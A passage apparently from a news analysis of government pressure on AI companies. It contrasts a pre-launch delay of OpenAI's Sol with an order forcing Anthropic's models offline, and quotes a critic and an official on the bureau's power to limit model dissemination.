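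A delay before launch harms users less than a sudden withdrawal. Nobody had built a business on Sol by 26 June, whereas Legion had built one partly on Fable. But a delay is harder to challenge. Legion could take the order against Anthropic to court, while a company that officials kept off OpenAI's list would have had no order to contest, no published criteria and no appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the government's overall approach as "a backdoor licensing regime".

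OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it agreed to cooperate two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.
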